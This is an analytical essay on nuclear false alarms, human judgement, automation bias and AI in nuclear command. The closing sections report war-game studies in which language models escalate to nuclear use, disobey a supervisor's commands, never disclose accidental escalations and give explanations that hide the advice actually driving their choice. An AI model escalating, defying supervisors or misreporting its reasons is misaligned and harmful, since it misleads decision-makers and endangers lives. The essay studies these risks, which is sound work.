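The best-known story about the alarm of 9 November 1979 may really be about the alarm of 3 June 1980. It is a second-hand recollection by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, who wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told him about a call at three in the morning. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, had phoned to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Unredacted (2012), the National Security Archive's blog, dates the call to 9 November 1979. But most accounts put that day's alarm in the middle of the morning, Washington time, and the hour of the call fits the June alarm better.

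The June alarm is the best documented. At 2:26 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's controller ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles approaching. A little later, the Pentagon's command center also received a report of submarine-launched missiles.

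Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The officers reached this conclusion because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were shown different attacks. The false data came from a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To test its lines, NORAD continuously transmitted a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and the chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to 2s.

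The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the error. They were less happy that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The conference had set its departure in motion. They also found "an air of confusion" while officers searched for the source of the error, and asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack masked by stray data.

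People did not always have something useful to do with extra minutes. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". This was probably the alarm of 3 October 1979, when, according to Hart and Goldwater, the radar at Mount Hebo misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile.

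### Petrov, 1983

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites on 26 September 1983 when the computer reported five American Minuteman missiles. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he knew the satellite system was new and might be faulty. History Hit's *Stanislav Petrov* adds that radar operators told him they had detected no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

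Writers disagree about what Petrov did next. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that he did not report an incoming attack, that his superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol and that he "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation". In Orlando's version he did nothing, although the rules required him to report to superiors who would almost certainly have ordered a launch. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputes both points on his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). He says Petrov did report to his superiors and told them that the alarm was false. Podvig relies on David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, for which Hoffman interviewed Petrov, and sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account.

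Podvig rejects two assumptions behind the claim that Petrov alone prevented a war: that the alarm stopped with him, and that the Soviet Union would have fired on warning. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three more levels would have assessed it: the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and then the General Staff. Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was working towards an option to launch while an attack was under way, but even that required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first. Podvig argues that the leadership would at most have responded to a satellite alarm by issuing a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate.

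This refutes the popular version, although Podvig overstates one step. He says it is certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, but he also writes that we don't know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. A confirmed alarm could have led to the preliminary command, and at a very tense time American intelligence might then have seen Soviet forces preparing to fire. Petrov removed that risk by going against a system whose designers, Podvig notes, were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment.

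### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from the coast of northern Norway to study the northern lights. On the screen it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

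The flight is well documented, but what happened around Yeltsin is not, and analysts disagree about how dangerous the moment was. The case is weak evidence for the value of human judgement, because the radar correctly detected a rocket and the officers watching it had no information that the computer lacked. The information they needed was in a letter that Russian officials had failed to pass on.

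### Orlando's case for user error

Orlando, who teaches at Benedictine College in the United States, builds a general argument on such episodes in "Salvific User Error: A Classical Take on AI and Nuclear Deterrence", published in the IISS journal *Survival* (2026). According to RTVI's summary, he draws on the deterrence theorists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling to argue that deterrence is stable when leaders have time, can communicate and can reassess the situation, all of which he thinks depends on people. He argues that people have prevented disaster by using common sense to depart from their instructions, whereas a machine would have followed them. In his view, the doubt, fear and caution that look like flaws in an operator keep deterrence stable.

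As Orlando says, people caught these errors, but they did so mostly by following procedure. In June 1980 the officers compared sources and conferred, as the conference system required. The one questionable instruction that night required SAC's duty officer to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack, and the controller obeyed it. The Air Force later changed the rule so that, in most conditions, the officer first compares NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. Petrov's case comes closest to the "user error" in Orlando's title, but Podvig's account contradicts Orlando's view that Petrov averted a launch order.

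Praising departures from procedure also carries a risk that the examples don't show, since someone might ignore instructions in order to fire. The designers of nuclear command added electronic locks and the rule that two people must act together because they did not trust individual initiative. The history therefore supports a narrower claim than Orlando's thesis, namely that officers should have the authority and independent information to reject a warning. His own conclusion is also fairly narrow, since he accepts AI for analysing data, for intelligence and for making systems more reliable, but opposes it for launch decisions.

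### Petrov's reasoning as arithmetic

Petrov's inference follows a rule of probability known as Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that an attack is real once an alarm has sounded:

P(attack | alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm (*p*) is 1 in 100,000, the chance that the system detects a real attack (*d*) is 0.99, and the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack (*f*) is 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented. In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. An officer who hears the alarm should therefore put the chance of a real attack at 99 in about 10,100, or roughly 1 per cent. Almost all the alarms would be false, despite the system's accuracy, because attacks are so rare.

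Petrov also knew that the system had reported five missiles. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five, while every false alarm shows five. About one of the 99 detected attacks would match what he saw, as would all 10,000 false alarms. The chance that the attack was real falls to about 1 in 10,000.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| What the officer sees and assumes | Chance that the attack is real |
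|---|---|
| An alarm, with nothing known about its size | About 1 per cent |
| Five missiles; 1 in 100 real attacks would start this way | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Five missiles; half of real attacks would start this way | About 1 in 200 |
| Five missiles; 1 in 100 real attacks would start this way, but a crisis has raised the prior chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 | About 1 per cent |
| A full-scale attack; every real attack looks like this, but only 1 in 100 false alarms do | About 50 per cent |

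The case in the last row resembles the November 1979 false alarm. The false data came from a simulation of a Soviet attack, so they looked like a real one. An officer who judged only by the size of the raid, as Petrov partly did, would have become more convinced that the attack was real. Checking the satellites and radars exposed the error.

The actual frequency of alarms makes each one even harder to believe. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences, or about one every 137 days. None concerned an attack, although one followed a real Soviet training launch of four missiles. If *f* is 1 in 137 instead of 1 in 1,000, the chance that an alarm at that level is real falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 740.

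Judgement of Petrov's kind can in one sense be formalised, since a short program could include a rule that treats very small attacks with suspicion. But somebody first has to think that the number of missiles matters, and then estimate how often a real attack would begin with five. There is no record of such attacks to count, so that estimate has to come from a view of American strategy, and the prior chance of attack from a view of the political situation that week. Software can suggest both figures, and a person can get them wrong. An adversary who learned of the rule could also exploit it by opening an attack with five missiles. Writing the reasoning down lets officials examine the assumptions before a crisis, but it does not replace the knowledge behind them.

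### Novelty and missing training data

In the January 2025 debate at CSIS, Scharre used Petrov's case to argue that AI systems "are terrible at adapting to novelty" and are effectively blind in situations outside their training data. Petrov knew things that were not in the alarm, whereas an AI would have done "whatever it was trained to do". Nobody has training data for nuclear war, so a system might work well in peacetime, earn its users' trust and then fail in a crisis. Mineiro conceded that training data are limited. Peter W. Singer, who writes on technology and war, made the same point about data in June 2026, in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Orlando adds that the slightest departure from standard procedure can paralyse or fool an AI, and cites as proof the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to screen out bots. That example is out of date, since software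 can now solve many of those puzzles.

Scharre's remark on novelty is too strong as a general statement about AI. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which has a language model write programs and keeps those that score best, found a larger cap set (a collection of grid points, no three on a line) in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. That answer was not in the training data. However, FunSearch could score each attempt automatically and discard the failures. An officer with a missile warning gets one attempt and cannot check the answer until after a warhead would have landed.

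An unfamiliar situation could still mislead a model. Suppose testers tell a model it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to live sensors. If the model gives the testers' statement more weight than evidence that the data are real, it will treat a real attack as part of the exercise. NORAD's officers faced the reverse problem in 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on their screens as real.

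A current language model would very probably classify five missiles as too few for a first strike. That would prove little, because Petrov's story appears in many texts of the kind used to train such models. A harder test would require the model to recognise a clue that nobody has written about, but engineers cannot, by definition, prepare a set of such clues in advance.

The lack of data matters more for some tasks than for others. Countries test missiles regularly, so a classifier that recognises a missile in flight can be trained on real launches. But nobody has a record of how a surprise nuclear attack begins, or of an adversary's preparations in the last hours before one. Software's estimates of an adversary's intentions would therefore be guesses based on war games and conventional wars. A general's estimates would be too, because no living officer has fought a nuclear war.

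Scharre's strongest point is therefore about testing more than novelty. He contrasted nuclear command with self-driving cars, which developers can test on the roads where they will operate and which have had accidents during development. Nobody can measure how often a warning system errs in a real nuclear crisis, and letting it have accidents in order to learn from them would be too dangerous. Both problems also apply to human crews, but different people looked at the data at SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon. If the same model advised all three, it might make the same mistake at each.

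### A record without a real attack

We know about these alarms because they ended well, so a list of them will make the people on duty look wise. Hart and Goldwater's counts partly answer this objection because they include routine, little-known alarms, none of which led to a launch either. But none of the alarms was a real attack, so the record is evidence of whether people can recognise a false alarm, not of whether they can recognise a true one. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it, or a program that always printed "false alarm", would have been right every time. A bias towards disbelief does little harm if a country plans to ride out an attack, but the senators' question about a real attack behind stray data remains unanswered for a country that relies on launching before the missiles land.

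People have also caused failures. In August 2007 an Air Force crew at Minot in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 by mistake and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed they were missing for 36 hours. Several people had skipped or cut short the checks that would have revealed the warheads. Scharre used the incident to argue that an organisation capable of such mistakes should not be trusted to add unreliable technology. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned the speakers at the CSIS debate, countered that an automatic alert to check that the nuclear weapons were accounted for before take-off would have been "a nice reminder". Scharre accepts simple checks of that kind.

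The Minot incident shows that people can miss plain facts when a task has become routine, and machines do well at such tasks. It is weak evidence about AI in particular, because a barcode scanner could have caught the error, and about warning, because the failure was in the custody of weapons. It counts against total exclusion if "AI" includes simple automation. Human error has also affected the warning system, as with the test data of 1979 and the lost Norwegian notice.

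Comparing data from different machines can also expose errors. The radars showed nothing when the faulty chip caused false reports of missiles in June 1980, and a computer could have made that comparison as easily as an officer. NORAD afterwards installed software to trace each message through the system and an alarm that sounds whenever an active missile warning goes out. In the calculation for Petrov's case, suppose that independent radars should by then have the missiles in view and would miss only 1 in 100 real attacks. If they detect nothing, the probability of an attack falls about a hundredfold, as much as it did with the five-missile clue. But this check is unavailable in the first minutes, before missiles have risen above the radars' horizon.

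A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggests that algorithms might be very good at early warning because they process information faster than humans, but adds that more people argue the opposite, citing the algorithms' errors. Checks added to catch errors can also fail. In the Department of Defense memorandum *False Missile Alert* (1980), the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that engineers had changed the software after the 3 June fault to recognise a repeat. When a similar error occurred three days later, the new check did not immediately identify it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. In a memo that Time summarised, Brown warned that the automated parts of the system would sometimes mislead, but saw no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step on ambiguous computer data.

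Brown's confidence depended on people being able to see that the data were ambiguous. In June 1980 they could, partly because the command posts' screens showed different numbers and SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. Software that merges every feed into a single picture could hide such contradictions unless its designers kept the separate readings visible.

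## How automated advice can replace the judgement of the people in charge

The second argument for exclusion is that AI will leave people throughout nuclear command approving decisions that software has in effect already made. In June 1980 officers could reject a false warning because their screens disagreed and a telephone call to NORAD brought contrary evidence. An officer who sees only one merged picture has the same formal authority but much less to base a refusal on.

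Keeping a human in the loop doesn't prevent automated advice from replacing that person's judgement, because it only requires a person to approve an action. The stricter standard of meaningful human control also requires that the person have the information, time and ability to decide independently. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warns that without closer study of these systems, leaders may be "more trapped by AI advice than empowered to navigate crises".

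### One warning, step by step

Imagine that during a tense week a country's infrared satellites pick up forty bright sources near an adversary's missile fields. The real causes are a fire at a fuel depot and an artillery exercise. A learned program merges the satellite data with intelligence reports and presents the result to a duty officer. (All the details and figures are invented.)

The program first selects what the officer sees. It discards 34 of the sources as background and displays six. It also ranks the intelligence reports, and a notice about the artillery exercise comes near the bottom because such notices rarely mattered in the training data. The officer could search for the notice but has no reason to.

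The program then groups the six sources under the heading "possible coordinated launch" and lists the responses that planners have stored for one, such as alerting the bombers and moving the president to safety. Waiting for the radars is not on the list, because nobody stored it as a response. If the heading had been "six unidentified heat sources", the officer might have started by asking what they were.

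The screen shows a confidence of 87 per cent next to the heading. The officer reads this as the chance that missiles are in the air. But the engineers obtained the figure from a test set in which half the cases were launches, far more than in real life. In that set, a score of 87 per cent means that the readings are 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, times as likely to come from a launch as from something else. If the chance of a launch was 1 in 1,000 before the readings, by Bayes' rule it is about 1 in 150 afterwards, and the number on the screen is about 130 times that.

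The officer has two minutes until the next conference. The possible launch is still beyond radar range, the raw satellite data are on another console, and nobody can explain in that time why the network gave that score. The officer can accept the assessment with one click, but would need reasons to reject it and might have to defend them later. The officer passes it on as "probable launch, high confidence". A second command agrees, and the president hears that two commands concur, although both are relying on the same merged picture.

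Everyone has followed procedure and the president is free to wait, but no person has checked the account of events that the decision depends on.

Suppose the officer passes on a share *a* of the program's correct warnings and a share *b* of its false ones. The officer's approval then multiplies the odds that a warning is correct by *a*/*b*.

| Officer | Correct warnings passed on (*a*) | False warnings passed on (*b*) | *a*/*b* |
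|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to the program | 98% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Distrusts the program | 10% | 9% | 1.1 |
| Tells the two apart | 98% | 10% | 9.8 |

An officer who approves or rejects almost everything a machine recommends adds almost no information. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, makes officers more likely to approve wrong recommendations, while distrust of the machine makes them more likely to reject correct ones. Most experiments measure only one of these effects.

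### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre's main example of humans being in the loop but not in control is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. At the CSIS debate he said its operators were "nominally in control" but did not understand a complex automated system in conditions new to them.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The classification criteria were very broad. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked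 the wider picture of the air traffic around them. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

Scharre describes the second case, which occurred on 2 April, in *Army of None*. A false track of a ballistic missile appeared while a battery's launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired, hitting a US Navy fighter.

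Neither is a clear case of automation bias. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any contrary evidence to overlook, and the officer in the second case misunderstood what the order would set off. Both cases still support Scharre's point that a person's presence is not a safeguard in itself. They apply only partly to nuclear command, where a decision passes through several levels and takes minutes, although a duty officer's part in it may take no longer than the Patriot crew's.

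### Experiments on deference

The experiment closest to a nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis summarised in Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*. Its 113 participants each went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one of the two groups with AI advice, the assessment was badly wrong in one of those four rounds.

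In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice, reliable until then | 31.4% |
| AI advice, wrong once before | 9.1% |

These percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, which would mean three, 11 and four launches. With groups that small, the true difference between the first two could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. Most participants had no relevant expertise and none had anything at stake. Tao also points out that no group received the same advice from a human expert. People might have followed a human just as readily, in which case the experiment shows deference to advice in general rather than to machines.

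Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn did compare human with machine advice in a much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) and published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with help from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew most. Deference also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the aid was said to be.

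On this evidence, the person most at risk of relying too much on automated advice might be a senior official who has used a chatbot and seen it do well, rather than the engineer who maintains the warning software. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes.

Military officers may be less prone to automation bias than the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the public, and found that the military group was less susceptible to the bias and had better-calibrated views of AI. The paper calls this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and suggests that general training in decision-making and specific training in AI both reduce the risk. This is the best experimental evidence against the critics, but the paper acknowledges that decisions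 high in an organisation about how to use AI can cause harm even if no individual operator is biased.

Expertise reduces deference in medicine too, but does not remove it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

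Advice from language models has a similar effect. In January 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School published experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants were about 25 percentage points more accurate when its answers were right and about 15 points less accurate when they were wrong. Wrong answers still reduced accuracy when the researchers set a time limit and when they paid for correct answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Defense One (2026) reports that users relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". This overstates the results, because the participants did not know when the researchers had made the chatbot wrong.

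### Distrust of a correct machine

People also reject good advice. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members misread the data under stress and reported that the plane was descending towards them, as they expected an attacking fighter to do.

In five experiments in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to rely on it, even when it had done better than the human forecaster they could choose instead. Seeing an algorithm make a mistake can therefore lead people to trust it less than its accuracy justifies.

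Scharre raised a version of this problem at the CSIS debate. If an algorithm predicts an attack and the president's advisers don't know whether to believe it, the prediction adds "more noise" to a chaotic situation, and arguing about the software may use up the time the prediction was supposed to save.

Commanders who rely on launching on warning fear missing a real attack as well as believing a false warning, so they will resist any remedy for automation bias that works by making officers reject more warnings, both true and false.

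### The information around the decision

In 2019 Shanahan, who was then running the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described himself as an unsurpassed advocate of military AI but made an exception for nuclear command, the "one area where I pause" (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019). He has since become more worried about systems outside nuclear command. In a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 11 September 2026, published as *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that changes the information around a decision, speeds up decision cycles, shapes "what commanders believe to be true" and increasingly acts on people's behalf, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

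Shanahan said that the most advanced models increase the familiar risk of automation bias and add something "more insidious and potentially more dangerous", which he called "epistemic capture". Read literally, the term describes a different failure. An officer with automation bias defers to the machine despite having their own judgement or contrary evidence. Under epistemic capture, the officer has no rival view because software supplied the facts, categories and alternatives they reasoned from, so telling them to think independently would do little good.

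An experiment at Princeton University in February 2026 illustrates how this could happen. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and an ordinary chatbot tended to support their first guess. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that this support acted like confirmatory evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". The participants reasoned for themselves, but from evidence that favoured their first guess.

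A week after Shanahan's speech, CNN described the kind of case he had warned about in 2025. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that during the war with Iran that spring, a report had circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's account, as relayed in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

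Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found out how the analyst had produced it. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer looks provisional in a chat window, but in the standard format it looked as if trained people had already checked it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model was under direct human supervision throughout. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, experts told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce.

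The case is limited as evidence because it relies on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command that supplied the original intelligence responded to CNN. Analysts have also made grave errors about weapons programmes without chatbots, as with Iraq before 2003. People did stop the operation, which supports those who trust human checks. But the officials checked late, while they still had time, and they could recall the aircraft, which they could not do with a launched missile.

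### The reply that tools only inform

Mineiro replies that AI programs are "tools and techniques" that support human judgement and cannot replace it. At the CSIS debate she argued that missile warning involves petabytes of data, far more than people can read. In her view, machines should therefore find patterns and calculate flight paths early in the process, which would leave the person more time to think about the consequences.

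Somebody or something has to filter the data. Before AI, officers already depended on rule-based programs, and presidents have always depended on staff who choose what goes into a briefing. AI should therefore be compared with these other filters, and a machine-learning filter that makes fewer mistakes would give the president a more accurate picture. Critics who object to any selection of information are objecting to something every large organisation does.

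However, Mineiro's distinction between informing a judgement and replacing it works better for some parts of the process than for others. A computed flight path leaves the officer's judgement intact, because the officer can compare it with a radar track minutes later, but a statement that an adversary probably intends to attack already contains the judgement the officer is supposed to make. Mineiro partly accepts this, since she does not want generative models to help devise the response. Her restriction would keep a language model from writing the president's list of options, but the selection of reports and the misleading 87 per cent in the imagined warning would remain.

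An audience member asked her how to counter automation bias when people decide under uncertainty and time pressure. She said the subject needed more resources and study, and admitted, "I don't have an easy answer for that."

### Whether leaders would defer

Singer, the writer on technology and war, argues in AI Frontiers that people with this fear misunderstand politicians. He thinks leaders would not hand over the most important decision of their lives or "blindly follow" a machine's advice against their own judgement. He writes that they are confident people who would not let software choose a Supreme Court nominee. A democratic leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would face a public outcry, and only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman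 of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

This argument is persuasive that presidents will not formally delegate the decision. It also makes it unlikely that a president who wants to wait would fire because a computer recommends it. But it assumes that the leader already holds a view that the advice contradicts. In the imagined warning, the president has no contrary view and may not know that software produced the assessment. He trusts a general, who trusts a duty officer. Distrust of AI in general would not protect him, and the Chinese ship report could have spread even among people who distrusted AI.

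People below the president make most of the decisions during a nuclear warning, as they did in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Vanity may keep politicians from deferring to a machine, but it is less likely to stop a junior officer who has two minutes and a procedure to follow.

Singer's own article contains the strongest evidence against relying on leaders to judge independently. He writes that leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous options came up in the first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. If software drafted the first options in a crisis that lasted minutes, a president could settle on one of them even if they didn't trust the software. Singer also notes that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

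*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that the risks of AI could make decision-makers more cautious about where they use it, but describes the evidence so far as "nascent" at best. Michael Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Politico, 2025) describes experts' fear that AI will instead come to dominate military decisions "even if no one ever formally gives it that much control".

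### Remedies and the clock

Giving officers separate instruments is one of two proposed remedies with some evidence from people working against a deadline. Officers used such instruments in June 1980 to establish that a warning was false. This evidence comes from real operations, but the systems were older and simpler than those the Pentagon now wants.

Separation matters because agreement is much weaker evidence when everyone relies on the same information. If each of three commands would miss a false warning one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they share one merged picture that hides the contradiction, all three may miss it one time in ten. A second AI may not provide an independent check either. When Tao ran the North Korea crises with language models as the participants, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs when it saw the false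 advice and in none without it. He therefore recommends running different systems in parallel, without feeding one's output into another.

The Arms Control Association proposes a stronger separation, a "firebreak" that would require a person to carry information from the early-warning system to the system that authorises nuclear use, so that a fault in one could not spread automatically to the other. But a person who only copies "probable launch, 87 per cent" from one screen to another exercises no judgement, so the firebreak protects against false information only if that person can also see the underlying readings.

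The other remedy with evidence under time pressure is training in which the machine fails. In Tao's experiment, where participants had less than two minutes for each crisis, seeing one bad assessment lowered the launch rate to about that of people without advice. Such training is cheap, and military exercises could easily include it. But the final test contained only a false warning, so the experiment measured *b* and not *a*. Nobody knows whether the participants had learned to tell good advice from bad or had simply stopped listening, and Dietvorst's results make the second explanation plausible. A better test would add a correct warning that the visible indicators did not support, and would take place some months after the training, because an officer may see thousands of correct outputs in between.

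Explainable AI has the weakest support as a safeguard during a warning. Scharre hopes for truly explainable AI, which would let engineers look inside a network and find what caused its output. At the CSIS debate he distinguished this from asking a language model to explain itself, which is possible now but can mislead. Tao found that GPT-3.5 launched after false advice in nine runs, and in five of them it did not mention the advice as a reason and instead described the harmless indicators as alarming. That model is old, but people also respond badly to explanations. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation that makes an officer more likely to accept both true and false warnings does not help the officer tell them apart.

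Engineers could still use a true explanation before they install the system, when they have months rather than minutes. According to Hirsh's article, the Pentagon's research agency is also seeking assurance in advance, through a $25 million programme to find out whether "mathematical guarantees" of AI reliability are possible.

Another approach is to make people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar measures reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, although users liked them less. A duty officer could record a first judgement from the separate sensor readings before opening the merged assessment. The 2021 experiment had no crisis deadline, however, and the extra step would use up some of the officer's two minutes.

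For reports from outside the warning system, Shanahan proposed in 2025 that leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. If the Chinese ship report had carried such a label, its readers would have known what to check before any aircraft took off. He also warned that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, so the analyst would have to attach the label when writing the report.

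## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

People under pressure often follow automated advice, so it matters what a language model would advise in a nuclear crisis. Researchers test this by having models act as national leaders, or as their advisers, in invented conflicts. Much of this work goes back to Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), who ran five models through a war game in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*. All five escalated, in some cases to nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 tests of twelve later models. In those tests, models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by ordering nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not make them safer.

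### Payne's tournament

The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

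The two fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other has a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what to actually do. Both sides chose at the same time.

The models had 30 options, which Payne ranked from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres). At 125, a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. At 450 it fires a tactical nuclear weapon at a military target, and at 725 it fires several. At 850 it threatens to destroy major cities. The models saw the descriptions but not the numbers.

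The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and the first side to lead by five points won. Payne also built in accidents. Any choice at 125 or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being raised by one to three steps, and only the player who made it knew the increase was unintended.

| Model | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Reached 1,000 |
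|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. It reached 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) twice, both times because an accident pushed up a lower choice (725 in one game and 950 in the other). Gemini made the only deliberate choice of 1,000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Claude was lucky with the random numbers and GPT-5.2 was unlucky. That is a fair criticism of the outcomes, since a two-step accident would also have taken Claude from 850 to 1,000, but it doesn't change what the models chose.

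No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so.

The models explained their choices mostly in terms of credibility and advantage. Gemini threatened the other side's population centres and wrote, "we either win together or perish together." GPT-5.2 was more restrained even when it escalated, and described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Claude showed something like Petrov's doubt when its intelligence agencies reported that the enemy might launch within hours. It noted significant gaps in the intelligence and wrote that acting on it "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". Its first move was to return its forces to their starting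 positions. A model's written reasons do not always reflect what produced its choice, and Payne treats whether they did in these games as an open question.

### The effect of a deadline

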